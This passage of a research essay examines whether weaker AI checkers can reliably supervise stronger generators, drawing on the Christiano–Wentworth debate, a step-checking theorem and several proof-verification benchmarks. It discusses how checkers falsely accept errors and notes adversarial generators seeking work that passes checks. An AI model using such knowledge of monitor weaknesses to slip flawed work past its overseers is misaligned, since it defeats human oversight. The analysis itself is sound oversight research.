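Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic about delegating work to AI systems, replied that most people's intuitions come from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. He compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches high. Building a 12-inch pile is easy. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program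 that halts can send back any program whose halting is in doubt.

Wentworth answered that borderline cases were a side issue and that adversarial pressure was the harder problem. A capable adversary searches for work that will pass the check, including work that doesn't look doubtful. He also thought the everyday examples depended on low standards. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and verifying that software is secure is harder than writing secure software.

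Christiano accepted much of this about software, but argued that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. He added that finding a hidden vulnerability in code may be very hard, but confirming a correct claim that it exists is usually easy, so AI systems could do the finding. He asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability whose existence is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

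Wentworth doubted that the lack of counterexamples meant much, since people would mostly fail to recognise them. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that one lawyer can expose a flaw in another's argument without the jurors being able to tell. Christiano replied that some flaws are harder to confirm than others, so we can look for ones that take ten or a hundred hours, or special expertise. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

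Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about software, partly because running an attack shows whether it works. Long arguments have no equivalent test. Another reader raised a problem that his proposal leaves open: if an AI system keeps pointing out flaws and people keep fixing them, nobody can tell when they have fixed the last one. A meaningful chance of catching a problem may be enough to deter a careless contractor, but a supervisor who wants to rely on a 20-step proof has to catch every error in it.

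In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that the two disagreed because Christiano finds verification "easy" in general, which would make delegation viable almost everywhere. Christiano objected that he had claimed only that verification is easier than generation. A refrigerator might have defects that its buyer will never notice, but he thought this mattered little unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the defects.

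The case for weak supervisors requires judging to be both easier than finding and easy enough for the supervisor to do.

### Where checking is cheap in practice

The AI researcher Jason Wei takes a more practical approach in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which sorts tasks by how the effort of checking them compares with the effort of doing them.

| Task | Checking compared with doing |
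|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku | much cheaper |
| Building a website like Instagram | much cheaper, since any layperson can see whether it works |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | about the same |
| Writing a program to process data | about the same, if the checker has to follow someone else's code |
| Writing an essay full of factual claims | can be more expensive |
| Proposing a new diet | far more expensive, since testing it on people takes years |

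How hard the website is to check depends on what the checker is looking for. A layperson can see that it loads and that photos appear, but not whether it is secure, which is the property Wentworth had in mind. The addition example shows that even a purely mechanical step can take as long to check as to do.

Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with good test cases, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. Sometimes preparation helps only partly, as with the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would confirm many answers but an obscure player would still take some research. Someone also has to do the preparation in advance. DeepMind's annotators had reference solutions because the problems were already solved, but nobody can prepare one for an open problem.

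Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that matter: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. He offers the law as a generalisation from experience. His best evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and AI systems have solved most of them.

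The law also suggests that the gap between checking and doing can stay only so large, because a good checker helps create a good producer. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. To find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, for example, it can propose many arrangements and measure each one.

### From a checker to a producer

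*Verify to Amplify* turns guess-and-check into a theorem about single steps. Take a problem whose solution has L steps. A generator is α-good for the problem if, after any correct partial solution that it writes, its next step is correct with probability at least α. Here α may be small. The method works as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. If the checker accepts the step, it becomes part of the solution, and the generator moves on to the next one.
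3. If the checker rejects it, the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If every attempt fails, the system outputs "I don't know".

Suppose α = 0.1 and L = 20. Unaided, the generator might write a fully correct solution with probability as low as 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With a perfect step checker, it needs 10 tries per step on average, so about 200 in all. With a perfect checker that judged only complete solutions, it would need to write about 10²⁰ of them. The retry limit is (1/α) ln(L/δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable chance of running out of tries. For δ = 0.01, the limit is 77 tries per step.

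"Correct" has to mean more here than it did for the function h. An α-good generator can extend every correct partial solution to a complete one, so the checker has to judge progress as well as validity. Otherwise a generator could write lines like 3a + 3b = 30 for all 20 steps, pass every check and never reach an answer.

Factoring shows how strong this requirement is. Suppose someone writes the smaller factor of a number one digit at a time. A random guess at the next digit is right about one time in ten. A checker that could tell whether the digits so far were right would recover a 1,000-digit factor in at most 10,000 checks, by trying every possible digit at each position. If factoring is as hard as people believe, no such checker can be fast, even though the finished factor is easy to check, much as with the choices in the circuit example.

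The theorem itself covers a checker that learns from experience and makes mistakes. It has four conditions:

- the generator is α-good for a share γ of the problems;
- the developer knows a suitable value of α;
- some checker in the class from which the method learns is perfect;
- during training, an expert labels steps correctly on request.

Several generators can meet the first condition together if, at each step, at least one of them has a chance α of being right. One might supply the calculus, another an induction and a third the geometry, and together they could solve a problem that none could solve alone.

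Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system that outputs a wrong solution on at most a fraction ε_s of problems and outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ. The terms ε_s and ε_c reflect false acceptance and false rejection respectively, and both shrink with more training. If the learning method never makes a false acceptance, ε_s is zero and every solution the system outputs is correct.

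### How errors add up

The theorem bounds errors over whole solutions. A checker can look excellent on single steps and still fall far short of what a long solution needs. Suppose it accepts every correct step and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Each proposal is then correct and accepted with probability α, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − α)f. The chance that an accepted step is right is therefore

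α / (α + (1 − α)f)

For α = 0.1 and f = 0.01, this is 0.1/0.109, or about 0.917. The chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.917²⁰, or about 0.18, so more than four-fifths of the solutions this checker passes contain a mistake, even though its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. This happens because the generator proposes about 165 wrong steps on the way to 20 accepted ones, and the checker accepts 1% of those wrong steps, or between one and two on average.

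| Chance of a correct next step (α) | Wrong steps accepted (f) | Accepted step is right | All 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.991 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.917 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.990 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.503 | 0.000001 |

The last three rows use the same checker with different generators. α is usually lower on harder problems, so a checker that works well on problems that are easy for the generator may be nearly useless on hard ones. For all 20 steps to be right 90% of the time at α = 0.1, the checker could accept only about 0.06% of wrong steps.

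If a checker never passes a wrong step, rejecting half of the correct steps only doubles the number of tries, from 200 to 400. If it passes 1% of wrong steps, rejecting half of the correct ones also lowers the chance that all 20 steps are right from 0.18 to about 0.04, because the generator makes more wrong attempts before a correct step is accepted, and each could pass.

These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, which may not be true. A checker that misses a particular kind of mistake will probably miss it every time, and a generator that often makes that mistake could have it accepted on the first try. If the generator's and checker's weaknesses don't overlap, the results could be much better than those in the table.

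*Verify to Amplify* shows that training a checker never to accept a wrong solution can lead to many false rejections. Imagine 1,000 candidate checkers, each of which rejects exactly one solution, a different one in each case. One candidate is perfect, but the learner isn't told which. A learner that must never accept a wrong solution has to reject each new solution until it has ruled out the candidate that rejects it, so it can make 999 false rejections. A learner allowed one false acceptance can accept every solution until it accepts a wrong one, which identifies the perfect checker. This is an extreme case, and for some other classes of checker, avoiding false acceptances adds few false rejections.

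The fourth condition requires an expert to label steps that come up in the system's own runs. In general, recordings of the generator working with a perfect checker are a poor substitute, because they never show what the generator does after a checker's mistake. The paper offers one way to label steps without an expert on call. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and someone writes them all down beforehand, a program can label a partial solution as correct if it matches the start of one of them. But whoever writes them down has to be able to solve the problem.

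## Does the ability to check follow the ability to solve?

A good step checker would be very useful, but the theory doesn't establish which models can be one. A model that can't solve a problem might still be able to check someone else's solution line by line, or it might accept whatever it reads. Researchers have tested this by measuring how well the same models solve problems and check solutions. The two abilities usually rise together, but the strength of the relationship depends on how difficult the problems are, who wrote the solutions, and whether we count false acceptances or false rejections.

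### Olympiad solutions, step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 checkers on problems near the limit of what AI models could then solve. Three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiad-level competitions. The study kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in all. Most of the solutions are proofs or other open-ended responses, so a checker can't simply compare a final answer with one it remembers.

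Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling every step. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, the same average time a contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad has to solve a problem. The solutions have about nine steps each, so the graders spent almost ten minutes per step, even though they had the official solution and could use software.

The labels cover both validity and justification. If a step uses a theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold, and "X follows from Y" earns no credit unless the solution has established Y. A step also counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even when its own inference is valid, a case that the function h does not settle. The experts marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong by this standard. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

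Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy and balanced F1. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so it is low whenever either share is low. The last column of this table can be calculated from those two shares and the step counts.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Agreement with experts |
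|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5 | 85.8 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 78.1 | 74.6 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 70.6 | 60.4 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 56.2 | 24.7 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 54.3 | 18.4 | 61% |
| Always says "correct" | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 0 | 58% |

The real checkers in the table all accepted at least 88% of the correct steps and differed mainly in how many wrong steps they caught. GPT-4.1 seldom rejected a step, but it was usually right when it did. It caught about 110 of the 780 wrong steps and rejected only 19 correct ones.

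Pandit and colleagues examined one mid-ranked checker, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. This is like concluding that x² and x are the same polynomial because they agree at x = 1. The human graders rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without commenting on the generalisation.

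Finding the first wrong step was harder than judging the whole solution. GPT-5's step labels led to the rejection of 94% of the faulty solutions. When Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first wrong step, it was right for only 63% of them. Some of the correct rejections may therefore have been made for the wrong reason.

Scores on older tests predicted these results poorly. The Qwen team's largest process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but scored 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, stronger generators and stricter labels, so the drops can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

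The models rank in roughly the same order as checkers as they do as solvers of very hard problems. Pandit and colleagues therefore suggest that checking may require some baseline of solving ability. They suggest this cautiously, and the evidence is only an approximate match between the two rankings.

### The bar set by a checker that always says "correct"

In the same study, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model wrote correctly with the share it judged accurately. The share judged accurately was higher in nearly every case. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than generating, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the generator.

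A checker that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its checking score equals the generator's writing score on every solution. Checking will therefore look easier than writing if a model scores even slightly higher than this checker.

To see how slightly, let c be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps that the checker accepts, and r the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Its agreement with the experts is

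ca + (1 − c)r

and this exceeds c exactly when

(1 − c)r > c(1 − a).

To pass, the checker has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. GPT-4.1 would pass easily on the full set of steps, since it rejected 110 wrong steps and 19 correct ones. But it missed 86% of the wrong steps, which is too many for it to supervise an olympiad solver.

The rule about earlier mistakes widens the difference further. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and everything after that depends on the error. The experts mark seven steps wrong, so the generator's score is 30%. A checker that spots the error at step 4 can fail the remaining steps without understanding them, and scores 100%. One good judgement then counts seven times. (A checker that misses the error can lose just as much.)

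A more basic problem with comparing the two rates is that a random guess of "correct" or "incorrect" will be right about half the time, while guessing will almost never produce an olympiad proof. The result shows that these models can find some of their own mistakes, but not that finding them takes less ability than avoiding them.

Models may also be unusually poor judges of their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in those from any other source. Gemini's mistakes were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so favouritism does not explain all of this. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so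 repeating the check did little to separate good proofs from bad. Ranking proofs by a different model's critiques would place a randomly chosen correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

### Checking by solving the problem again

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured each checker's own solving ability. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 4,444 mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. They measured a model's solving ability by its share of right answers, and a problem's easiness by the average share across models. Each model then judged solutions written by all 15 models, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions where possible.

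The models in this study judged whole solutions, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. The results therefore apply only indirectly to checking individual steps. Rejecting a solution for flawed reasoning counted as a false rejection if the final answer was right.

Checkers recognised correct solutions more often on easy problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the checkers' written reasoning. Checkers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. On harder problems, their own answer is more often wrong, so they reject correct solutions that disagree with it. A language model that reviewed these false rejections on hard problems found a mistake in the checker's own solution in 39.1% of them. The mistake may not have caused the rejection, and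 most false rejections didn't contain one, so re-solving probably explains only part of the pattern.

A simple calculation shows what would happen if a checker did nothing else. Suppose it solves the problem afresh and accepts a solution exactly when the answers match. Let p be the chance that its own answer is right. Let s be the chance that its answer matches a wrong solution's answer when its own is wrong too. Then it

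- accepts a correct solution with probability p;
- rejects a wrong solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)s.

| Chance of solving the problem (p) | Chance of sharing the wrong answer (s) | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 92% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

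When the checker and generator seldom reach the same wrong answer, the checker's solving ability strongly affects how often it accepts correct solutions but has little effect on how often it rejects wrong ones, which matches what Zhou and colleagues observed. In the last row, the checker does worse than chance because it often reaches the same wrong answer as the generator. This might be why checkers scored below chance on the hardest verbal problems, which were multiple-choice and so offered few wrong answers. But real checkers accept solutions more readily than the calculation assumes. In most pairings of checker and generator, they accepted over 70% of correct solutions on problems that every generator could sometimes solve.

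A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers needs the solver's ability, so it is of little use on problems it can't solve, which is where a supervisor would most need it. This may be less of a problem for step checking, because a proof often has no final answer to compare, and a checker that judges each step from the earlier ones has less reason to solve the whole problem. It could still try to derive each line itself, as a reader must when given only the claim that a² + b² = 58.

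### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

The generator's ability mainly affected how often verifiers accepted wrong solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators more often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, while strong generators more often miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so each later line looks sound.

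Errors get harder to detect as the generator improves, which is a problem for weak supervisors because the checker stays the same. Checking therefore helps most when the generator is weak. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points.

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better checkers. The relationship looked different once Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty:

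| Problems | How often models solve them | How checking changes with the checker's solving ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | levels off at about 65% balanced accuracy in mathematics, and stays flat elsewhere |
| Medium | 40–50% | rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | rises steadily until the checker solves about 90%, then rises steeply |

(The introduction to *Variation in Verification* gives the flat pattern to easy problems and the threshold to hard ones. The detailed results reverse this, and they fit better with a later experiment in which stronger checkers brought little benefit on hard problems.)

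In that experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter solutions. With strong generators, and at both extremes of difficulty, the small model helped almost as much as the large one, but only because neither helped much. Filtering raised the share of right answers by about ten percentage points at most.

The 15 models in the main experiments are now old, and most were small, so the flat line on hard problems may reflect the limits of these models. A much stronger solver might check the same problems well. Zhou and colleagues report that the findings about difficulty and about generators also held for models trained to reason at length, though extended reasoning changed how those models handled wrong solutions.

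### Newer models come apart

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 as both provers and checkers on university mathematics, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The checkers judged complete proofs and had to locate and explain the errors. Another model compared their explanations with those of experts, and a correct verdict earned full credit only if the explanations agreed. The experts distinguished fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

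For 31 of the exam problems, Kong and colleagues could compare how well a model proved the theorem with how well it judged other proofs of it. These are six of the 11 entries.

| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound reason | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63 |
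| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49 |

The best prover and the best checker were each mediocre at the other task. Across all 11 entries, the rank correlation between proving and balanced F1 for checking was 0.214. Proving had a rank correlation of 0.784 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.492 with accepting valid ones, so better provers tended to catch more errors but also rejected more valid proofs.

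The low overall figure is fragile because it comes from only 91 proofs and depends on which summary score is used. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the same results, gives a correlation of about −0.16. On the full benchmark of 888 proofs, the correlation between balanced F1 and success at undergraduate proofs is about 0.6, and GPT-5.5 nearly ties for first place as a checker. An automatic checker graded the provers, so its mistakes also affect their scores.

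The high correlation for rejecting invalid proofs is more worrying for supervision, because a weak checker does harm when it accepts an invalid proof. Part of the correlation may reflect strictness, since any checker catches more errors if it rejects more proofs. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these to overly strict standards, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error.

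In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from research mathematics, three models judged each step of the same seven-step proof. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted every step, while GPT-5 rejected one because it contained an unjustified clause. GPT-5 acknowledged that the proof never used the clause and that the main argument was correct, but still rejected the whole proof. The researchers call this unwarranted, though the step might well have failed under the labelling rules of *Hard2Verify*. Such a disagreement is about what counts as a correct step, and is little evidence of whether the checker could follow the mathematics.

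Avoiding an error and noticing it also seem to be partly separate skills. GPT-5.5's failed proofs more often had a wrong overall approach than a faulty inference, and they were seldom incomplete. Yet faulty inferences and incomplete arguments made up nearly 90% of the errors it missed when checking proofs. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the proofs it checked came from various models and may have contained more errors of those kinds.

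Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a small formal language that a program can check. The models often wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when shown the same inferences in isolation, so they could judge these steps but failed to apply that judgement while writing.

The formal language also makes it easier to compare writing with checking, though the result depends on how strictly the program marks the proofs. On the simplest set of problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fully correct proofs 60% of the time, or 94% if the program overlooked minor slips. As a checker, it correctly judged about 90% of the proofs written by itself and by another model, o3. Here too, guessing would get about half right, since the test contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs. Checking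 therefore looks much easier than writing under strict marking, and about as hard when the program overlooks minor slips.

### What would show that solving ability is required

A correlation between models' solving and checking scores doesn't show that checking requires the ability to solve. Larger and newer models tend to have more mathematical knowledge, draw inferences more reliably and handle longer texts better. These improvements help with both tasks, so the scores would rise together even if neither ability depended on the other.

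Some evidence suggests that a checker need not be as good at solving problems as the generator. GLM-5.2 proved far fewer of the exam theorems than GPT-5.5 but had a higher balanced F1 as a checker. *The Future of Facts* cites evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they can't match it, although choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether a given answer is right.

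Checking may still require a minimum level of solving ability. The model gpt-oss-120b could prove 6% of the theorems and gave sound reasons for rejecting a third of the invalid proofs, while accepting nearly all the valid ones. That is better than accepting every proof but far from what a supervisor needs. It may also have caught errors mostly on the few theorems it could prove, in which case even this success would depend on solving ability.

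One test would be to measure a checker's balanced accuracy only on problems it never solves. Zhou and colleagues' 64 attempts per problem would suit this test, but they group problems by average difficulty across models, so a particular checker may be able to solve some of the "hard" ones. If a checker's balanced accuracy fell to 50% on the problems it never solves, the case that checking requires the ability to solve would be much stronger. If it stayed well above 50%, solving a problem could not be a requirement for checking it.

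Researchers can also change one ability and see whether the other follows. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert judgements. When they combined eight of its verdicts on each proof, it checked 94 held-out proofs better than GPT-5.5 did, although the model they started from was a much weaker prover than GPT-5.5. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that a trained checker with 8 billion parameters is competitive with leading commercial models. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues argue in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) that small models already have the mathematics they need to check proofs but don't use it reliably when given a general prompt. These results count against the claim that checking strictly requires the ability to solve, unless the training or prompting also made the models much better at solving.

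Most of these experiments compare checking with solving the whole problem, but checking a step may require only the ability to produce that step. A model could fail to prove an olympiad problem because it doesn't find the key construction, yet be able to derive each line once given that construction. If it checked the proof correctly, that would show that checking doesn't require the ability to find the whole proof, but not whether it requires the ability to derive each step.

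To test this, an experimenter could give a model the problem and the earlier steps, and ask it to prove the next claim. In a separate run, the model would judge whether an attempted proof of the same claim, sometimes containing an error, was correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's formal language would suit this experiment because their tests already include filling in missing steps and a program can mark the results. If the model could reliably tell good proofs from bad ones for claims it repeatedly fails to prove, checking a step would not require the competence to produce it, at least for steps of that kind.

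## Raising a weaker checker to the level of a stronger one

A weak checker that accepts a flawed proof may lack the ability to detect the flaw, or may have the ability but not use it. In the first case the supervisor needs a better checker, but in the second, better instructions, a little training or a second opinion might be enough.

### Six models and three sets of proofs

Naik and colleagues compared four open models with two leading ones as proof checkers. The open models were GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. The leading models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, three collections of olympiad-level proofs that language models wrote and human experts graded. The checkers gave one verdict on each whole proof, without a reference solution or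 a marking scheme.

Balanced accuracy, averaged over the three sets and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting. When Naik and colleagues asked for the same verdict three times, the open models also gave three matching answers less often, by up to 25 percentage points.

False acceptance accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. The open models' false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the leading models', while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. (The paper calls false acceptances "false negatives", so its charts are easy to misread.) In *Hard2Verify*, too, checkers differed mainly in how many wrong steps they caught.

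The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. Under a strict prompt called GIMO, which has the checker go through the proof step by step, most models accepted almost no wrong proofs but also rejected many correct ones. The balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at its high setting dropped by 27.3 points, more than twice the difference between the best and worst models. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same effect in a smaller model, which accepted 75% of solutions with correct final answers under a general prompt and 16% under GIMO.

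Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker working step by step may flag a local problem that the proof as a whole resolves. The function h, which has no access to later steps, would have the same weakness. But the cause may be GIMO's high standard more than the division into steps. One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues later adopted also has the checker work step by step, but includes an instruction to overlook minor notation problems.

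### Repeating the mistake or repairing it

When Naik and colleagues read the explanations behind false acceptances, they found two common failures.

In the first, the checker repeats the flawed reasoning and endorses it. Their example is a proof that combines inequalities in an invalid way. A simpler, invented case is the step "a > b and c > d, so a − c > b − d". This fails for a = 5, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 0, because a − c is 2 and b − d is 4. A checker that writes "subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the claim" has restated the step without testing it.

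In the second, the checker invents an argument that the proof lacks. Suppose a proof is meant to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but covers only even n. A checker can supply the odd case in one line: if n is odd, n² and n are both odd, so their sum is even. The checker may then accept the proof without noting that the case was missing.

The second failure requires some ability to produce mathematics. A checker that could not prove the odd case might have rejected the proof, so greater solving ability can sometimes lead to false acceptance. The mistake does little harm here because the theorem is true, but it would do more if the missing case were false and the checker invented a flawed argument for it.

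### Twelve prompts and 137 errors

Naik and colleagues then tested whether GPT-OSS-120B could find the errors it had missed, if it had the right instructions.

1. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, of which 140 were wrong.
2. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each wrong proof, with the reference solution and marking scheme in front of it. The researchers inspected 15 of these descriptions.
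3. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The goal was that, for every wrong proof, at least one prompt would lead the model to the error that GPT-5 Mini had described.
4. In a separate call, GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each objection matched the description.

The search produced 12 prompts that together found 137 of the 140 errors. (The paper's introduction gives the number missed as five, not three.) No single prompt found nearly as many, and the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", found 108. With the "False Lemma Verifier" prompt, the checker looks for small counterexamples to each lemma. With "Proof Repair", it tries to repair the proof and rejects it if it needs repair, so its habit of filling in missing arguments becomes a way to detect them.

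The same 12 prompts worked better for some models than others. GPT-OSS-20B also detected 137 errors with them, but Qwen3.5-35B detected only 90. About 85% of these detections matched the descriptions, so GPT-OSS-20B found roughly 117 errors for the right reason and Qwen3.5-35B found roughly 76.

These results show that a small model can usually produce the right objection to a flawed proof, but not that it can tell the right objection from a wrong one. Some of the prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to reject many correct proofs, up to 37.3%. If each of 12 prompts independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, 72% of correct proofs would draw at least one objection. The researchers could compare the objections with descriptions of the errors, but a supervisor with a new proof would have to work out which of up to 12 objections were sound.

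### Turning objections into a verdict

To get a usable verdict, Naik and colleagues ran a second search, this time for balanced accuracy. The resulting method calls the checker 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one for checking that every theorem's conditions hold. The method accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

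An invented example shows what voting can do if the calls make independent errors.

| | One call | At least 8 of 12 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 85% | 98% |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 40% | 6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 96% |

If all 12 calls made the same errors, voting would change nothing. The observed gains fall between these extremes. The largest gain Naik and colleagues describe was on ProofBench, where Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and the share of proofs on which three runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. This put it ahead of both leading models on ProofBench.

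The variety of prompts seems to matter. Calling the checker 12 times with its best single prompt worked less well than varying the prompts, even when the researchers chose the most favourable threshold afterwards. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as the original prompt, so checking the proof several separate times apparently helps too.

### Where the extra competence came from

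Naik and colleagues conclude that small models fail to use an ability they already have. The main objection is that their method used competence from outside those models. A stronger model wrote the prompts, another model that had the solutions identified the errors, and human grades determined which prompts and threshold to keep.

Some of the 12 error-finding prompts also contain mathematical hints, so a checker that finds an error after reading one has had some help. One prompt includes a warning that a statement can hold modulo each prime factor of n without holding modulo n. Another includes a description of what happens when you remove an edge from a star-shaped graph. Claude Code had instructions to write general prompts, but the graph example seems to come from one particular problem.

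This objection weakens the conclusion without overturning it. The final voting prompts give mostly general advice, and nobody adapts them to the proof under review. They also helped models other than the one used in the search, and helped on sets other than the one that supplied the 200 proofs. A model can't determine from general advice whether a new inequality holds, so it must work that out itself. The experiment does show that someone more competent may have to set up the weak checker, using problems whose solutions are already known. A supervisor could do this once and reuse the prompts, as long as new proofs contain similar kinds of errors.

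The comparison with the leading models is also uneven, because the open models had 12 calls and a tuned set of prompts, while the leading models had neither. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble still accepted 14% of wrong proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at its high setting, which is a large difference for a supervisor worried about false acceptance.

More direct help can remove the difference between small and large checkers. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave checkers proofs from IMO-GradingBench, each with a reference solution. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about 100 times as much, agreed 85.5% of the time. A checker that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Grayzel suggests that the reference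 solution spares the checker some work. This fits with what Naik and colleagues found, though the two studies used different measures and somewhat different pass marks. The benefit may also depend on the checker. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave a marking scheme to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose only from 23% to 24%.

### Training a checker to reason about each step

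Training can partly substitute for a good prompt. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which they called ThinkPRM, to write out their reasoning about each step instead of only scoring it.

They first tried models that already reasoned at length, without further training, and found them unreliable. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space. These failures do look like unused ability, because a model that never reaches a verdict scores badly however good it is at mathematics.

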